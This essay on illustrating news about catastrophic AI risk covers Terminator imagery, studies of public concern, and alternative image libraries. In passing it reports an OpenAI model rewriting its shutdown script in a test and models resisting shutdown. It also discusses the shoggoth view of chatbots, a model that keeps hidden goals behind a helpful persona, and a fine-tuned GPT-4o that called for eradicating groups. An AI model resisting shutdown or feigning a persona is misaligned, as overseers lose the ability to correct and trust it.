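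Ridicule doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to public concern about catastrophic risk from AI. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement, signed by prominent scientists and company heads, that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that the most common reason for disagreeing was that other problems mattered more, while 23.4% of those who disagreed rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. A few may have found the idea laughable and given a more polite reason.

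### What the asteroid films did

Films can help a cause that sounds far-fetched. skluug gives the example of the search for dangerous asteroids, which the philosopher Toby Ord describes in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020). Scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters, and proposed only in 1980 that one had killed the dinosaurs. Yet astronomers have now found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids between one and ten kilometres across. The 1998 films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* drew a lot of public attention, and Ord thinks they helped the search keep its political support.

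The order of events makes this a weaker precedent than it sounds. By Ord's account, the scientists had already gone to the US Congress and won support from both parties. Then the comet Shoemaker–Levy hit Jupiter and left a mark the size of the Earth, which was on the news, and the films came after that. Asked whether people concerned about other risks could repeat the success, Ord was "not that optimistic", because the asteroid researchers had been lucky with both the comet and the films. The danger from AI is also easier to dispute than the danger from asteroids. As Robert Wiblin, one of the interviewers, said, it is hard to deny what a huge rock would do to the Earth.

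Arden Koehler, the other interviewer, pointed out that there are already films about AI. *The Terminator* is fourteen years older than *Armageddon*, and for decades no comparable public programme followed it. The asteroid films reached an audience that had recently seen an impact on the news, and a government that already understood what it was funding. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly explain the success of *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, by noting that many of its viewers could remember bombed cities.

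A film still above a news article reminds readers of a story they may know, but it doesn't lay out causes and consequences as a two-hour film does.

### Skynet's charisma

Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, make the most developed argument that the film makes people worry too much about AI compared with other threats. They borrow the idea of charisma from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it for leaders whose followers treat them as having exceptional, almost supernatural powers. Some animals have a similar appeal. People care a great deal about the Siberian tiger and hardly at all about the sandy blind mole-rat, which is also endangered. They argue that Skynet, like the tiger, attracts far more concern than less charismatic threats to humanity such as climate change.

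They combine this with the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry". If the pool doesn't grow, more worry about Skynet leaves less for other things. To many people in rich countries, climate change seems like odd weather and bumpy flights, while the worst of it falls on the poor, so it attracts less worry than Skynet.

Agar and Vilaça judge whether a worry has grown for a good reason by asking whether new evidence about the threat caused it. They use the example of *The Last of Us*, a television series in which a fungus infects people's brains and civilization collapses. A study that found the fungus in mice would be a reason to worry more, but good acting in the series is not. By the same standard, a Terminator picture gives readers no reason to raise their estimate of AI risk.

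This is a fair point about pictures, but it doesn't show that people worry too much. To show that, Agar and Vilaça would need to know how much people worry and how much they should, and they say they offer no estimate of the risk. They also accept that a film can push concern in the right direction. *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) showed an abrupt ice age that climate scientists don't expect, yet it made climate change more charismatic.

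The available data don't fit the theory well. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. People may still worry too little about the climate, but fear of AI hasn't displaced that concern. In the survey that Good Authority describes, reminders of killer-robot films also had little effect on most people.

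Part of the argument is also out of date. Agar and Vilaça wrote in early 2025 that Skynet would be a radical departure from language models trained on internet text. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was far less serious than a nuclear war, but it counts as evidence by their own standard, so part of any recent rise in worry has a better basis than films.

### Catastrophe headlines and present harms

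No published experiment appears to have tested whether a Terminator image above an article on catastrophic risk makes readers take the risk less seriously. The 2020 experiment with film villains comes closest, but it measured support for AI. Support fell when the villains appeared beside a warning, which isn't what one would expect if the images had led people to dismiss the warning. The other useful experiments tested words rather than images.

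The largest set of experiments comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed in subject but not in tone.

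The catastrophe headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, compared with the control group. Readers evidently don't dismiss the subject when a newspaper presents it soberly. Whether they would if a picture of a metal skull appeared above the headline is unknown. A future experiment could use these results as a baseline, and the increase should be smaller with the picture if it trivializes the risk.

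The same headlines did not lower people's belief that AI can cause present harm. In the first experiment they raised it by 0.18 points, and in the third the change was not significant after correction for the number of tests. In every group, people thought AI was both more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe and more likely to cause them.

One result points the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter 0.42 points less, out of ten, if they happened. After correction, this result just missed significance (p = .051). The third experiment repeated the question with more people and found a small rise of 0.11, with a margin of error that I estimate from the published p-value at about 0.3 either way.

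 A fall of more than about 0.2 points is therefore unlikely, at least right after a single reading.

These experiments answer the claim that individual readers can worry about only one AI risk at a time, but they don't show what happens to budgets, laws or newspaper space. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes the same distinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the larger argument into steps: talk of extinction increases hype and investment, gives technology executives a bigger role and lets companies steer the debate towards the future. For each step, the paper examines whether the effect is real, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it takes attention from present harms. It accepts that executives who resist regulation could be a distraction, but notes that companies also talk a great deal about immediate harms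 that could hurt their brands. For a newsroom, the most concrete trade-off is space. A homepage has one lead picture, so a skull there takes the place of another image even if readers can worry about several risks at once.

### What moves people to act

People can be concerned about a risk without acting on it. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want public pressure for regulation, asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling.

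Messages about jobs did best in the test, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Some theme has to come last even if every message is persuasive, so the result doesn't show that people dismissed the risk. Someone can believe that AI might end humanity and still be more willing to sign a petition about jobs.

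The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and respond less to dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They say they haven't tested these explanations for AI. The first doesn't fit their results very well, because weapons of mass destruction drew more interest than existential risk, and the strong interest in children is partly due to news of teenagers' suicides. The third fits better. If it is right, Terminator imagery does little to make people respond, since it makes the danger easy to picture without connecting it to their lives. But the test included no pictures, and the researchers suggest testing imagery later.

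### Stories with a victim

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes the best evidence for vividness, an experiment that Tabi Ward led for an honours thesis. Ward's team wrote short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one with statistics about the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern before and after.

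Every story raised concern, and stories about a single victim raised it more. People also rated those stories as more vivid, and a statistical analysis suggested that vividness explained the difference. That explanation is less certain than the difference itself, since people may have rated a story as vivid because it moved them. The most compelling story, about the victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was the only one set in a hypothetical future, so a story can move people even if its events haven't happened.

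The stories in the experiment were vivid because they had a victim. The Terminator is vivid too, but the usual picture of its metal skull shows only the attacker, so the experiment gives more support to a picture of somebody the danger could hurt. A striking style may not be enough. In the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, a one-line message in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt reality did so badly that it pulled down the average for mental health. A single line may be too short to make readers care about the speaker, and a single picture could have the same problem.

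More concern isn't always better. The researchers mention that the television series *Chernobyl* may have made people too afraid of nuclear power, but they don't say how worried people should be about AI. One reader replied that raising concern is a good goal only if people also learn something true.

### Ridicule in 2026

Piper spoke in 2021 and skluug wrote in early 2022, before ChatGPT, when someone who raised the subject at work might well have been the only person there who had heard of it. In 2023 the heads of leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction, and Britain held an international summit on AI safety. Agar and Vilaça recall that a reference to Skynet introduced the subject when Elon Musk discussed superintelligence with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. The reference didn't stop Sunak from taking part. By late 2026 such conversations are ordinary news,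 and an official who worries about losing control of AI shares that worry with many respected people.

The fear of sounding crazy is therefore a weaker reason to avoid the film than it used to be, but the case for using it has also weakened. Yglesias recommended the Terminator after meeting a student whose classmates had never thought about AI safety. Readers who see the subject in the news every week don't need a film to introduce it.

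People still ridicule catastrophic risk, however. When Emma Hoes announced the Zurich results in 2025, she wrote that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepted the finding but called the label "totally inappropriate". Anyone who wants to dismiss the risk can call it science fiction, and a newspaper makes that easier when it prints a film still above a minister's warning, regardless of the article's content.

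## Illustrating a story about catastrophic risk

An editor who decides not to use an image from a film still needs another picture to run above the minister's warning. An AI catastrophe hasn't happened, so there is nothing to photograph. Articles about nuclear war, by contrast, can use pictures of Hiroshima, and articles about climate change can use pictures of last year's floods.

The usual advice on accuracy is hard to apply to a story about catastrophic risk. Dihal and Duarte want pictures to show what AI can do "without extrapolating into an unlikely future". They object to pictures that suggest superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, because these encourage unrealistic fears. That is good advice for a story about a bank's chatbot, but an article about extinction is about a possible future, and its sources may disagree about how unlikely that future is.

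Even an artist who ignored the advice would have trouble deciding what to draw. The 2023 statement on extinction is only 22 words long because its signatories don't necessarily agree on what the threat might look like, according to *Q&A* (2023), an interview in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. A detailed picture of a burning city would associate them with a scenario that many may not believe in.

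An editor can illustrate the story honestly with a picture of something that exists now, such as a person, a document or a test result, and a caption explaining how it relates to the future risk. A drawing is also honest if nobody could mistake it for a photograph or a forecast.

### People, documents and protests

A portrait of whoever gives the warning is the easiest choice, and it shows readers who is worried. But hundreds of people signed the 2023 statement, and a picture of one of them makes the statement look like one person's opinion.

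A portrait can also shift attention from the technology to a person's character. In April 2026, *The New Yorker* ran a many-faced picture of Sam Altman that the artist David Szauder made with generative AI. The Verge Today interpreted it to mean that Altman can't be trusted. For an article about whether AI could escape human control, a plain portrait and a good quotation would be better. Jacobs (2023), the editor of *TIME*, recalls Altman telling the magazine that he was "very optimistic, and prepared for things to go super wrong at any point".

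The 2023 statement is short enough to print in full as the picture. Readers then see the warning but not the reasons for it, and the words will be too small to read in a thumbnail. An article about an experiment could show, for example, the shutdown script that an OpenAI model rewrote, with the altered lines marked. The caption would have to explain the code and make clear that this was a test. A photograph of a parliamentary hearing shows that officials take the subject seriously, but readers would need the caption to know what the hearing was about.

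Photographs of protests show that the worry extends beyond experts. A tight crop can make thirty people look like a large crowd, so the caption should give the number of protesters. The editor also needs to know what they are protesting. In February 2026 TIME published a cover called "The People vs. AI", with photographs by Benedict Evans. The story's subjects include nurses, filmmakers, a Texas pastor, and parents whose child had become attached to a chatbot before dying by suicide. The worries Jacobs describes are mostly about families, work and data centres. Using a picture of such people to illustrate an article on extinction would imply a fear they may not have.

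### Data centres, charts and old disasters

Data centres and chips are real, and they show that AI depends on buildings, money and electricity. They suit an article about limiting the computing power available to AI companies. If they illustrate a more general warning, readers will probably expect a different story. The cover of MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026) issue reads "Power hungry" and is about the energy data centres need. Many Americans also know data centres as something a company wants to build near their homes.

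A chart can show how fast AI is improving, which is part of the argument for worrying about it. Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory* charts the best score on an index of AI ability, which rises from 5 in early 2023 to 53.4. The index combines ten tests of skills such as coding and scientific reasoning. Artificial Analysis, the company behind it, recalculates old scores whenever it changes the tests, as it did in September 2026, so a chart saved before then may not match a later one. More seriously, a steep line looks like rising danger, although the index measures only ability.

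Charts of expert forecasts need similar care. *Superintelligence Imagined*, an art contest brief from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, cites a 10% chance that AI will outperform experts across a wide range of tasks by 2027. This is a forecast of when such AI will exist, but a hurried designer could easily label it a forecast of disaster. A chart should also show how widely the experts' answers vary, since an average hides their disagreement.

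Simple drawings can explain the argument itself. *All images from the WaitButWhy sequence on AI* collects the pictures from a 2015 blog post by Tim Urban and argues that they convey the main ideas of AI risk almost without the text. This is one admirer's opinion, but a newspaper could easily test it by showing a drawing to a few colleagues and asking what it means.

Editors can also use a photograph of an earlier disaster. In The Guardian's *AI race 'raises risk of tech Hindenburg disaster'* (2026), Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, warns of an accident that destroys confidence in the technology. A photograph of the burning *Hindenburg* would suit that article because Wooldridge made the comparison. It would suit an article about extinction poorly, since the fire killed 36 people and the rest of the world continued without airships.

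An editor illustrating an article about AI weapons has more images to choose from, because some of the equipment already exists. Nadibaidze (2024) argues in *Visuals of AI in the military domain* for alternatives to the humanoid "killer robot". A photograph of the drone or targeting screen discussed in the article would be one such alternative.

### Film stills and the shoggoth

A film still is easiest to justify when the article discusses the film or the work it is based on. UnHerd (2026) used one with an article about the name of Anthropic's Mythos model, which the article connects with H.P. Lovecraft's horror stories. The still comes from *The Call of Cthulhu* (2005), and the caption gives the film's title, its year and the source of the still.

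In an article on catastrophic risk, the caption should also identify the relevant part of the plot. A caption might read, "HAL 9000, the fictional computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), resists being switched off. Some AI models have also resisted shutdown in tests."

AI researchers have their own monster, the shoggoth, which comes from Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*, written in 1931. Shoggoths are shapeless servants that grow eyes and limbs as they need them and eventually rebel against their makers. At the end of December 2022, a month after ChatGPT came out, an X user posted a crude drawing of two tentacled creatures. One was labeled "GPT-3", after the OpenAI language model. The other wore a smiling mask, and its label added "RLHF", short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.

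The joke is that this training makes the model polite without making it less strange. Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?* reprints part of a 2023 *New York Times* article in which Kevin Roose describes seeing the creature on an AI executive's laptop. The executive called it "the most important meme in A.I."

Goujon and Ricci, in *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, studied 1,271 posts and 630 images that linked shoggoths with AI. They found that people shared the drawing to show they belonged to a group that got the joke, and also used it to teach. The best-known teaching version, from February 2023, has three labels. The monster's body stands for the first stage of training, on huge amounts of text from the internet. A small human face stands for further training on selected examples, and the smiley stands for human feedback.

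Unlike a metal skull, this version shows readers something true about how companies make chatbots. It also has no robot body and expresses a fear that many researchers have, that a model's good behaviour may not reveal what it would do in other circumstances. But using it means taking a side in an open dispute about what is underneath that behaviour.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a range of views on whether a language model has goals of its own behind the assistant it plays. At one extreme, the model is a shoggoth that has its own goals and plays the helpful assistant only while that suits it. At the other, the model is more like an operating system running a simulation in which the assistant is a character, and it has no goals of its own. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, are unsure which view is right, but they say a shoggoth that abandons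 the assistant persona altogether doesn't match experience with these models so far.

The same experiment can fit both pictures. *The Monster Inside ChatGPT*, a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece by Berg and Rosenblatt (2025), describes how they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on a few examples of insecure computer code, then asked it more than 10,000 neutral questions about the future of various groups of people. Some of the answers called for the eradication of Jews or of white people, although the model stayed helpful at other times. Berg and Rosenblatt concluded that the friendly "face paint" comes off easily. Marks and colleagues instead explain such results by the fact that someone who slips security holes into code is more likely to be malicious, so the training leads the model to play a more malicious character. A newspaper that illustrated this experiment with a shoggoth would be choosing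 Berg and Rosenblatt's explanation.

Some researchers doubt that there is one creature behind the mask. In *What's With the Shoggoths?*, Lambert recounts a 2023 discussion in which one person suggested that a model might be just "a pile of masks", and another replied that something has to be doing the acting.

Readers who don't know the joke may see a symbol of world domination. Cartoonists have used the octopus that way for at least 150 years, as Burton (2024) points out in *The Octopus Is Back*, and Victorian readers saw Britain as an octopus with a colony in each arm. Burton, a historian, complains that the AI version amuses people when it ought to expose exploitation. Farrell and Shalizi (2023), in *Behold the AI Shoggoth*, use the monster to make the calmer point that language models resemble older systems, namely markets and bureaucracies.

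The shoggoth works best inside an article about how companies train chatbots, with its labels and a caption such as "In this joke among AI researchers, the smiling mask stands for the training that makes a chatbot polite. Researchers disagree about whether anything like the monster exists." It would puzzle many readers as the main picture above a general warning, and some would take it for another film villain.

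### Covers that tried to picture the danger

*TIME* used only words on its 2023 cover, "The End of Humanity: How Real is the Risk?", with the letters "a" and "i" glowing in "humanity". Jacobs recalls that the issue went online days after the extinction statement. TheWrap's *Time Cover on AI Declaring ‘End of Humanity’ Slammed as Fake News* quotes angry replies to the headline on Twitter, including "Tech doomers at it again". A handful of tweets can't show what most readers thought, but they do show that a magazine can leave out the robot and still be accused of scaremongering.

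Earlier in 2023, *TIME* put a conversation with ChatGPT on its cover. According to 80 Level's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Featured on TIME Magazine's Cover*, the reporters asked the chatbot about their own headline, "The AI Arms Race Is Changing Everything", and part of its answer was that some people might find the headline "sensational or alarmist". The cover easily passes the honesty test because it shows a real product in use, but it can't convey much danger because a chat window looks harmless.

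Christoph Niemann's "New Horizons", the cover of *The New Yorker* for 13 April 2026, is about how harmless AI seems. Giant robots with red eyes loom under a red sky over a person cheerfully using a computer. In an interview with Mashable, which Creative Collaboration's *AI bots are coming for us!* (2026) reprints, Niemann said that AI always feels benign to use: "It's designed to feel harmless and fun." The robots misrepresent real software as much as any stock picture does, but few people would take the drawing literally, and the user's good mood gives them something to think about. Niemann's worries in the interview were about artists' livelihoods, so a reader who sees human extinction in the cover may be going further than he did.

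An early jacket for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also relied on words. It had plain lettering, a red glow over part of the subtitle, and no picture of a machine. *IABIED advertisement design competition* (2025) invited the public to design advertisements for places such as a San Francisco billboard and the subway, with up to four prizes of $1,000. The book's *Media Kit* offers the press covers and background images. The jacket is the obvious picture for a review, but above a news story about AI risk it would advertise one side.

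### A robotic head above a report on public fears

Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports on the Zurich experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, in which people worried more about present harms than about extinction. The page describes its picture as "This shows a robotic head." The caption repeats a sentence from the article about differing views of risk and doesn't mention the head. The credit names only the website, so readers can't tell how the picture was made.

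A robotic head has little to do with the lost jobs, bias and disinformation in the article. If it suggests either kind of risk, it is probably the future catastrophe, which people worried about less. It does tell readers at a glance that the article is about AI, even in a thumbnail. Any replacement will lose some of that speed, and each of these has a further cost:

- Headlines from the experiments, one about extinction beside one about bias. Caption: "Participants read headlines like these. Those who read about extinction still worried more about present harms." The type would be hard to read on a phone. Also, anyone who saw the picture without its caption could take the study's rewritten headlines for real news.
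- A bar chart of how people rated the two kinds of harm. Caption: "How capable people think AI is of causing each kind of harm. The chart shows opinions, not the size of the risks." Readers would get the main finding immediately but no sense of what the harms are like. Without the caption, the chart could pass for a ranking of real dangers.
- A photograph of someone the newsroom has interviewed, such as a translator who has lost work to AI. Caption: "[Name] lost most of her clients to AI software. People in the study worried more about present harms, including lost jobs, than about extinction." This is the most engaging of the three, but it needs a reporter and a photographer, and the catastrophic risk disappears from the picture.

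The chart is the best choice for a website that mainly republishes university announcements, because the study supplies the numbers. A newspaper with time to find the translator should use the photograph.

### What the picture libraries offer

Commercial libraries have plenty of pictures for this subject, but few that a serious newspaper could use. A search for "superintelligence" on PhotoDune returns 47 results, including "Deviant AI superintelligence enslaving its creator" and a picture of a man in virtual-reality glasses, happy at having just achieved superintelligence. Specialist publications use generic pictures too. *Introduction* (Goudarzi, 2025) opens an issue on disruptive technology of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the magazine behind the Doomsday Clock, with a picture from the free library Pixabay captioned "Illustration of artificial intelligence."

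None of the 20 pictures on the main page of the *Images of AI library*, an alternative collection from Better Images of AI, is clearly about catastrophic risk. They cover subjects such as mining, weaving, data and the limits of classification. Some of the titles could mislead a hurried editor. "Model Collapse" is about AI systems that get worse when they train on their own output, and the "Frontier Models" series shows settlers in the American West. "Wire Bound", in which cracked stone hands reach out of a tangle of wires, looks ominous, but its subject is hidden labour.

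The library has this gap because it aims to show AI as it is now, so editors are unlikely to find many pictures of superintelligence there.

Campaigners have tried to fill the gap. The Future of Life Institute's contest offered five prizes of $10,000 for work that explains how superintelligence might threaten humanity. The judges wanted entries to be scientifically plausible because they thought an unrealistic picture was unlikely to make people take the danger seriously. They gave more weight, however, to how well an entry conveyed the risk. The institute lists a video with animated LEGO scenes among the winners. A newspaper could use a frame from such a work if the caption named the contest and its sponsor. It would also need the artist's permission, because entrants kept their copyright and licensed only the institute to distribute their work.

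## Finding and commissioning alternative images

Better Images of AI runs the best-known alternative image library, which offers free pictures meant to replace clichéd images of AI with more accurate ones. It is a good place to start looking for pictures for everyday stories about AI, but it has few useful ones for a story about extinction.

### Who runs and pays for the library

The library opened on 14 December 2021 with only a few pictures. Price (2021) reported in *New Resource* that their subjects included computer vision, language processing and the "click workers" who label training data for AI systems. We and AI, a volunteer nonprofit, coordinates the project. The BBC's research department supplied pictures and helped build the website, and the main academic partner is the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge.

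The project's funding has come from separate sources, none of them regular. A public research grant paid for the roundtables behind the 2023 guide, AI4Media paid for new pictures later that year, and two universities have sponsored competitions. Rees (2023), in *Co-creating better images of AI*, quotes Tania Duarte, the founder of We and AI, calling the project "an unfunded non-profit" that relies heavily on volunteers and donated art. In their guide, Dihal and Duarte admitted that people wanted more pictures and advice than the project could afford to provide, especially from the Global South.

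The library is therefore small. It had 26 pictures at the time of the 2022 workshops, grew to 36, and gained 30 more in November 2023. Better Images of AI has since added pictures from the competitions and from a project that reuses old images, but it doesn't appear to publish a current total or a download count.

### From a conversation to a picture

Rees describes a workshop at Science Gallery London in July 2023 that produced two of the library's pictures. More than 50 people took part, including artists, technologists and local officials. An artist talked to an AI specialist for about 15 minutes, and then everyone drew for another 15.

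The artist Yasmine Boudiaf interviewed Tamsin Nooney of the BBC's research department, who explained how a language model could summarise a podcast and label its parts. Boudiaf's picture, "Data Processing", shows three groups of simple human figures around a plain page. Squiggly bands travel from the people to the page, where they become straight lines. The picture represents a program that turns the talk in a meeting into a short written summary. It would suit a story about software that writes meeting minutes, because it shows what the program does without giving it a body.

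AIxDESIGN, a design research group, ran the AI4Media commission more formally. Its *OPEN CALL Better Images of Responsible AI* explains that applicants didn't need to know much about AI, because the organisers would help each chosen artist develop a brief. The artists then met the team twice to present ideas and get feedback before delivering three final pictures. A quarter of the selection score depended on whether mainstream media could use the work as stock images, and another quarter on the artist's interest in critical views of technology, though a picture that does well on one criterion can easily do badly on the other.

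One of the 14 resulting pictures is Jazmin Morris's photograph "Braided Networks 1". A young brown woman with cornrows looks to one side, wearing a structure of braided rods and balls on her hair. The structure copies the usual diagram of a neural network, in which lines connect circles. Morris explains in AI4Media's *Better Images of Responsible AI* that the hours needed to style the hair stand for the unseen work behind AI, much of it by women of colour. Without a caption, most readers would notice a striking portrait but not the neural network.

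The designer Clarote drew "Power/Profit" for the same commission. Men in suits sit around a table, somebody works in a data centre, and people stand along a production line. Enormous hands, one holding a phone, control the scenes, and network diagrams and melting emojis fill the gaps. *AI's image problem*, an article in the telecoms trade publication Capacity Media, uses the drawing and notes that it works whichever way up it is.

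### A brief can ask for too much

Cambridge University commissioned seven pictures from the collage artist Hanna Barakat to represent the diversity of its teaching about AI. Aisha Sobey, who was behind the project, wanted the people in them to be both diverse and anonymous. That is hard to depict because an anonymous figure has few identifying features. The brief then became more historical, but the archives had few suitable pictures, and many of those lacked an open licence.

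One of Barakat's solutions was to represent women with a shadow. "Shadow Work" is a black-and-white picture of a man changing a cable on the Bombe, a codebreaking machine from the Second World War. The shadow of a woman in old-fashioned clothes falls across him. Many of the codebreakers at Bletchley Park were women, and the shadow reflects this history without making anyone a token.

In *Hanna Barakat’s image collection & the paradoxes of depicting diversity in AI*, the artist (Barakat, 2025) describes how hard it is to show diverse people without tokenising them and warns against expecting the pictures to have much subversive power. Sobey adds that the project did not solve the problem. An editor can avoid some of this difficulty by giving each picture a single purpose.

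### The description, the licence and the credit

Better Images of AI publishes a written description with each picture, which newsrooms can edit into alternative text for readers who can't see it. The descriptions do need editing. In late 2024, "Rare Metals 1" and "Rare Metals 2" had the same one. Several also explain what a picture symbolises, when a blind reader of a news story mainly needs to know what it shows.

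The pictures carry Creative Commons licences, usually CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone use and alter a picture, even for profit, as long as they credit the maker, link to the licence and mention any changes. For "AI City", Emily Rand's drawing from the London workshop, Rees gives a credit line listing the artist, the London Office of Technology and Innovation (which helped to run the event), the library, the title and the licence. A picture desk that crops the drawing should say so in the credit. The line is much longer than "Getty Images", so the desk may want to check that the website's template doesn't cut it off.

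### Building pictures from old ones

A newsroom can also make its own pictures from museum and library collections. AIhub's *Playbook released with guidance on creating images of AI* (2025) announced a free 38-page manual for doing this in January 2025. AIxDESIGN wrote it with the Netherlands Institute for Sound & Vision, a media archive. In the playbook, Flynn, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *Archival Images of AI*, take the reader through four stages:

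1. Choose a subject. The playbook's suggestions include image recognition, data labelling, deepfakes and people's fatigue with AI.
2. Search the archives, with more than the obvious word. Someone looking for "robot" might try "automation", limit the results to one period, or search for an opposite. For a picture about bias in science, the playbook suggests "witch" and "intuitive".
3. Question the image. Whose point of view does it show, and who is missing?
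4. Change it, using one of nine techniques for remixing pictures.

"Frontier Models 1", by Barakat, shows what this can produce. A train heads west through a landscape with a few settlements. Over the scene lie five boxes like those an image-recognition program draws around objects, with labels such as "settler" and "the future awaits". One label says "indigenous population", but there is nobody to go with it. The picture would suit an article about who is missing from an AI system's data. (The title is a pun on "frontier models", the industry's term for its most capable systems.)

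The old pictures are often free and very detailed. Flynn and colleagues point to a list of more than 1,000 institutions with open collections. They worked with three image-makers for three months to test and improve the method, and held an online session with more than 50 people to learn how participants use archives. This was a good test of whether artists could use the playbook, but it didn't test what readers made of the pictures. News sites should label such pictures as collages, because an altered historical photograph can look real.

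### Visualising AI and other sponsors

The AI laboratory Google DeepMind has its own image collection, Visualising AI. Artists talk to the company's scientists, engineers and ethicists, then make pictures that avoid robots and glowing brains. The method resembles the London workshop's, except that all the experts work for the company.

The sponsor seems to have affected the choice of subjects more than the quality of the pictures. The first four releases of *Visualising AI* contain more than 60 pictures in the project co-lead's portfolio. About half cover applications of AI or its use in science, and 13 cover safety or responsibility. The collection includes awkward subjects, such as data labellers and the way AI can amplify bias. But no title in the first three releases mentions lost jobs or the electricity AI uses, though one picture is called "Energy efficiency".

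A company may reasonably pay for a picture of its own technology, just as it may hand out a photograph of its new factory. A newspaper could use DeepMind's picture of fusion research above a story about fusion, but the same picture would be a bad choice above a story about regulating Google, however good the drawing. The newspaper should credit DeepMind in either case.

Critics of the industry also choose their subjects. AI4Media asked for pictures of hidden labour, power and resource extraction. Lupton (2026), whose collages were inspired by Better Images of AI, wants to draw attention to the "exploitative and extractive ethos" of big AI companies. These are legitimate subjects, but a picture about exploitation is no more neutral than one about scientific progress. For a story about a hospital trial in which AI caught more cancers, a photograph of the scanner and the radiologist fits better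 than a company's swirl of colour or a collage about mining.

### What commercial libraries have changed

The big commercial libraries don't seem to have changed much, though they do offer some plainer pictures, such as one on iStock of a woman using a chatbot. Runciman, the editor at BCS, told Better Images of AI, "Stock libraries need to do better."

Low pay is part of the explanation. Duarte says in Rees's article that the big libraries often pay the maker of a picture $5 to $25, which leaves no time to research AI and encourages copying. An illustrator who spent two days on a picture and received $25 would earn about $1.50 an hour. Search engines also favour familiar pictures, as Vrabič Dežman noted, so even an illustrator who does the research may not find buyers.

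### Who uses the alternatives

In a report to the public funder, Dihal and Duarte say that *TIME*, *The Independent* and *The Washington Post* regularly use the library. Deutsche Welle and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have also used its pictures. The Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism, replaced a human-like picture of AI because of the guide. These examples are good evidence that serious publications find the pictures usable.

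The report also gives a much less reliable figure of 261,000 uses, which is the number of results Google News returned for "better images of AI" in March 2024. The library had about 66 pictures, so each would have been used nearly 4,000 times on average. Google's totals are rough estimates, and the results could include articles that discuss the project or contain the same words. Nobody could have checked the report's claim that all 261,000 pages displayed one of the pictures.

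The licence requires a credit, so a researcher could get a better count by searching each newspaper's website for the library's name. They could then compare the number of library pictures in those articles with the newspaper's total number of illustrated stories about AI. This would miss uncredited uses, but it would show whether a newspaper uses the library every week or used it only twice in 2023.

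The library also has gaps. Mustaklem told the Reuters Institute about a healthcare client for whom none of the library's pictures worked, and thought the problem was too big for one organisation to solve. Some newsrooms use only photographs, so they will reject most of the collection. They could try "Braided Networks" or Fritzchens Fritz's close-ups of computer chips, one of which looks like a city seen from a satellite.

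### Small screens and new clichés

"Power/Profit" shows how accuracy and legibility can conflict. Clarote wanted to convey how people, companies and resources are entangled in AI, and found it very difficult to separate them. A reader can explore the drawing on a magazine page, but in a square thumbnail on a phone, the men, hands and emojis would probably look like bright specks. "Braided Networks 1" should stay legible at that size because it has one face and a clear outline. "Strawberries and milk", in which images of the food become more pixelated from left to right, is also simple, but a square crop might remove the sequence that explains it.

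The alternatives could also become clichés. Going by their descriptions, 17 of the 20 pictures on the library's main page in late 2024 contained circuits, wires, or the pixels and glitches of a damaged file. Six descriptions mentioned hands. Three pictures had blue circuits or cables, although blue is on the guide's list of things to avoid. But 19 of the 20 came from the heritage project, and Barakat made 13, so the similarity mostly reflects one artist's style. That style would become a cliché if hundreds of other illustrators copied it, as they copied the image of touching fingers.

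Some alternatives also misrepresent what AI can do. Janet Turra's collage "Ground Up and Spat Out" won a commendation in a Cambridge competition. AIhub's *Public competition for better images of AI* (2025) describes it as a tongue-in-cheek suggestion that AI is just a "meat grinder" that chops up the internet and spits it back out. In another competition, the artist IceMing drew parrots, some of them tethered, in reference to "stochastic parrots", Emily Bender and colleagues' term for language models that put words together by probability, without understanding.

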